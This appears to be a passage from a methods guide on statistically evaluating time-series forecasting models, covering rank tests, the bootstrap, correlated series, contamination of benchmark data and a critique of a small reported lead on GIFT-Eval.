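To find out whether a lead would hold on other series, we can test the ranks. The Friedman test asks whether $k$ methods, ranked separately on each of $N$ series, have average ranks $R_j$ that differ more than random rankings would:

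$$\chi^2_F = \frac{12N}{k(k+1)}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{k} R_j^2 - \frac{k(k+1)^2}{4}\right) .$$

If it finds a difference, the Nemenyi interval gives the gap that two average ranks need to count as different:

$$\mathrm{CD} = q\,\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}} ,$$

where $q$ depends on the number of methods (2.34 for three and 3.27 for twelve, at the 5% level). Methods X, Y and Z from the averaging example have average ranks of 1.67, 1.67 and 2.67 on three series. The Friedman statistic is 2.0, and random rankings reach that 53% of the time. The required gap is 1.91, and separating ranks that are 1 apart would take at least eleven series.

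Published tables often fall short of this. LiveHouse-TS ranked 12 methods on ten datasets, which requires a gap of 5.27 in average rank. By RMSE, Chronos-2, TiRex, Moirai 2.0 and Sundial are too close to the leader, TimesFM 2.5, to separate from it. The gap is large enough only for lower-ranked methods such as Toto.

The bootstrap is more flexible because it works with any averaging rule. We draw $N$ series at random with replacement, recompute the final summary, repeat a thousand times or more, and take the middle 95% of the results as an interval. For X and Y there are only 27 equally likely draws. Y has the lower mean MASE in the 19 draws that include the third series, and X has the lower one in the other eight, so Y's lead depends on that series.

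A bootstrap interval can also show that a headline gain is uncertain. *Heads, Not Backbones* (2026), on forecasting financial returns, reports a 6.42% gain in CRPS for one network at one step ahead, but it also reports that the interval from resampling the five test periods included zero. Five periods allow only 126 different resamples, so the interval is itself rough.

Both methods assume that the series are independent. If the score differences of $N$ series have an average correlation of $r$, the series carry about as much information as $N/(1+(N-1)r)$ independent ones. For example, a hundred series with an average correlation of 0.1 carry about as much information as nine independent ones. Score differences for shops in one town, shares in one market or sensors on one machine can easily be that correlated, and a bootstrap that ignores this correlation gives intervals that are much too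 narrow.

The remedy is to resample units that are closer to independent. *Assessment and added value estimation of an ensemble approach* (2015), a study of solar radiation forecasts, resampled whole days, keeping all the locations of a day together, so its intervals reflect variation over time but not between places. Weather often persists for several days, so longer blocks might have been safer. On a benchmark, the natural unit to resample is the dataset. GIFT-Eval's 97 tasks come from 23 datasets, and if tasks from one dataset behave alike, the Nemenyi gap should be about twice as wide as the formula gives for 97 tasks.

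Resampling series can't make up for using a single forecast origin, because every series is then evaluated over the same period. Tests over time and tests over series answer different questions, and a claim that one method is generally better needs both.

### How many series, and how fresh

Benchmarks that pair series with text are often small. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* lists earlier ones with 2, 3, 8 and 9 datasets, and finds that model rankings are "quite unstable" on benchmarks with fewer than 20 variables, the usual size. Its own benchmark, TimesX, has 190 variables, ten from each of 19 domains.

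The smaller one method's lead over another, the more series are needed to establish it. If the ratio of the two methods' errors varies from series to series with a standard deviation of about 20%, then 20 independent series can establish a lead of about 9%, and 190 a lead of about 3%. A lead of half a percent would take about 6,100 series.

Adding more series doesn't help if they are the wrong kind. On an earlier benchmark with synthetic texts, the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash beat TimesFM 2.5 by a wide margin, and letting Gemini revise TimesFM's forecasts with code did even better. On TimesX, the order reversed.

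Models may also have seen old test data in training. On 120 search-trend variables, Gemini's MASE was 0.514 before its knowledge cutoff of June 2024 and 0.594 afterwards, while TimesFM's rose only from 0.563 to 0.573. Gemini was therefore more accurate before the cutoff, and TimesFM after it. Goktas, Riaño-Briceño and colleagues (2026) also count overlap with training data among the main faults of existing evaluation frameworks. Testing only on data from after every model's release, as Nicolaysen did, avoids the problem but leaves a short test period.

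### A lead of 0.003

On 15 October 2026, Mistral's *Introducing Timestral* (2026) announced that the largest Timestral model, with 209 million parameters, ranked first on GIFT-Eval, TIME and fev-bench. In the technical report, *Timestral* by Petralia, Gavaudan and colleagues (2026), the model scores 0.6575 for MASE on GIFT-Eval, and its closest rival, t0-gamma from The Forecasting Company, scores 0.6608. Under GIFT-Eval's averaging rule, both scores are errors relative to the seasonal naive forecast, so Timestral's typical error is 0.5% lower than t0-gamma's.

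The table shows the MASE results on all three benchmarks, with fev-bench's skill scores converted to relative errors. The last column gives the largest standard deviation of the per-task error ratios at which the lead would still be significant if tasks were independent.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Timestral-209M | t0-gamma | Lead | Largest spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIFT-Eval | 97 | 0.6575 | 0.6608 | 0.5% | 2.5% |
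| TIME | 98 | 0.6262 | 0.6370 | 1.7% | 8.6% |
| fev-bench | 100 | 0.6051 | 0.6201 | 2.4% | 12.5% |

The GIFT-Eval lead counts as a real difference only if the ratio of Timestral-209M's error to Chronos-2's has a standard deviation across tasks below 2.5%, or below 1.2% if the 23 datasets are the independent units. In Nicolaysen's results for 2025, that ratio had a standard deviation of 1.7% across nine neighbouring zones, even though the same quantity was measured in each. GIFT-Eval's tasks differ far more from one another, so their spread is probably above 2.5%. On MASE, the two models are best treated as tied on GIFT-Eval.

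The rest of the table is better evidence. Timestral-209M also leads on the measures of whole distributions in all three benchmarks, by 1.3% to 2.2%. On IND-Eval, a set of 187 industrial tasks that Mistral ran itself, it leads t0-gamma by about 7%. These results all favor Timestral-209M, but they are not independent, because the MASE and the distribution measures score the same forecasts. Petralia and colleagues also plot win rates and report that the model wins a majority of tasks against every selected competitor. A bare majority would be weak evidence, because with 97 independent tasks a model needs 59 wins, or 61%, to reject a 50% win rate at the 5% level.

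A first-place ranking also depends on which systems are compared. Mistral's claim to first place covers 83 pretrained models that forecast GIFT-Eval's series without further training. A month earlier, the whole leaderboard had 130 entries, according to *TW3Cast* (Rochet, 2026), and the top two by mean rank were systems that use agents or language models to produce or choose forecasts. Rochet's own system, which picks among fine-tuned models for each task, came third. Rankings also depend on the measure. In Mistral's table, Falcon-2.0 is fourth on GIFT-Eval by MASE and 21st by CRPS.

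A difference this small should rarely decide which model to use. In a developer's blog post, *Mistral's Timestral is #1 by 0.003 MASE. I ran it*, slabb (2026) tested Timestral on recent Paris weather. With one summer of history, the largest model did worse than repeating yesterday's values, and with three years it beat every baseline by a third. One developer's test on one city is thin evidence, but the amount of history plausibly matters more than a half-percent difference between models.

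Hyndman (2026), in *Evaluating time series foundation model claims*, recommends that organizations ignore leaderboards and run rolling-origin tests on their own data. He wants the statistical baselines built properly, with tuning and combinations of methods, because the new models in papers often beat weak versions of them. He cites a study that found only 6% of 401 datasets had not been used to train any of 22 foundation models, and he warns that even series outside the training data can be correlated with series in it through shared shocks such as COVID.

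Hyndman also wants comparisons to include computing requirements, where the evidence is less one-sided than his description of statistical models as fast and computationally light. On Nicolaysen's laptop-class processor, fitting one SARIMA model took 17.8 seconds, though a single fit serves many forecasts. The smallest Timestral model forecast all nine zones in 0.14 seconds, and the largest took 1.8 seconds. The largest model took about thirteen times as long as the smallest, but its error in 2025 was only slightly lower, at 6.21% against 6.25%.

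### One score or several

A composite score merges several measures into one number. Zatri, Rziki and Zine-Dine (2026), in *A Hybrid Evaluation Metric for Time Series Forecasting*, combine the size of the errors with the correlation $\rho$ between the forecast and the actual values:

$$\mathrm{HEM}_\alpha = \alpha\,\frac{\mathrm{RMSE}}{\sigma_y} + (1-\alpha)(1-\rho) ,$$

where $\sigma_y$ is the standard deviation of the actual values and lower scores are better. The weight $\alpha$ says how much the user cares about size compared with shape. Zatri and colleagues concede that composites often hide what each part contributes, and answer that theirs has only two parts and an explicit weight. They scored five models on household electricity, Netflix share prices and temperatures, and the ranking changed with both the data and $\alpha$.

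In the running example, the two parts are 1.22 and 0.74 for the late forecast and 1.27 and 0 for the high one, so the high forecast scores better for any $\alpha$ below 0.93. The flat forecast has the lowest RMSE of the three but no score unless $\alpha$ is 1, because correlation is undefined for a constant. The second part can't exceed 2, while the first has no limit, so one very bad forecast can dominate the score despite the weight the user chose, much as SARIMA's failures did in the SPINEX benchmark.

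Reporting the two parts separately is better for readers, who can combine them with their own weight but can't recover them from the total. A composite is useful when software has to pick a model automatically and needs a single number. Whoever sets the weight should then base it on the consequences of the decision, and do so before seeing the scores.

Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto (2026), in *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?*, object to rankings by average error altogether, asking, "When a model reduces MSE by 0.003, what has truly improved?" They propose adding diagnostics of structure, such as whether a forecast preserves the strength of the trend and seasonality, and of usefulness for decisions. They also suggest plotting the distribution of errors over individual test windows to show the conditions under which a model fails.

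The window plots take little effort and are nearly always worth making. The structural diagnostics need an error measure beside them, because the late and high forecasts would both pass a test of whether the rise and fall has the right strength. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto argue that a large error in a window with an abrupt change may reflect an irregular series and not a poor model. That may be true, but in the earlier example the irregular hours were the ones that cost the utility money, so a diagnostic shouldn't be used to justify leaving them out.

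### What to report

- The exact formula of every measure. For directional accuracy this includes the reference point and the treatment of ties, for DTW the local cost, window and normalization, and for "MAD" which of the three quantities it is.
- The seasonal period $m$, the data behind the MASE's scale, and the software with its version and settings.
- Every excluded series or window, the rule that excluded it, any filled-in values, and the scores with and without them.
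- The averaging rule: what counts as one unit, the order of averaging and taking ratios, any clipping, and the number of series and origins.
- The uncertainty: an interval or a test, what it treats as independent, and how many comparisons the tester made.
- The scores of the seasonal naive forecast and the simple methods on the same windows, and whether the test period comes after the release of every pretrained model.

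For the flat forecast in the running example, such a report would include a MASE of 1.17, calculated with $m = 1$ and a scale of 2 from all six training values, and a mean error of 0.67. It would also include the naive forecast's MASE of 1.83 and note that the results cover one series, one origin and six steps, with no exclusions. It would give no interval, because a single origin isn't enough to estimate one.
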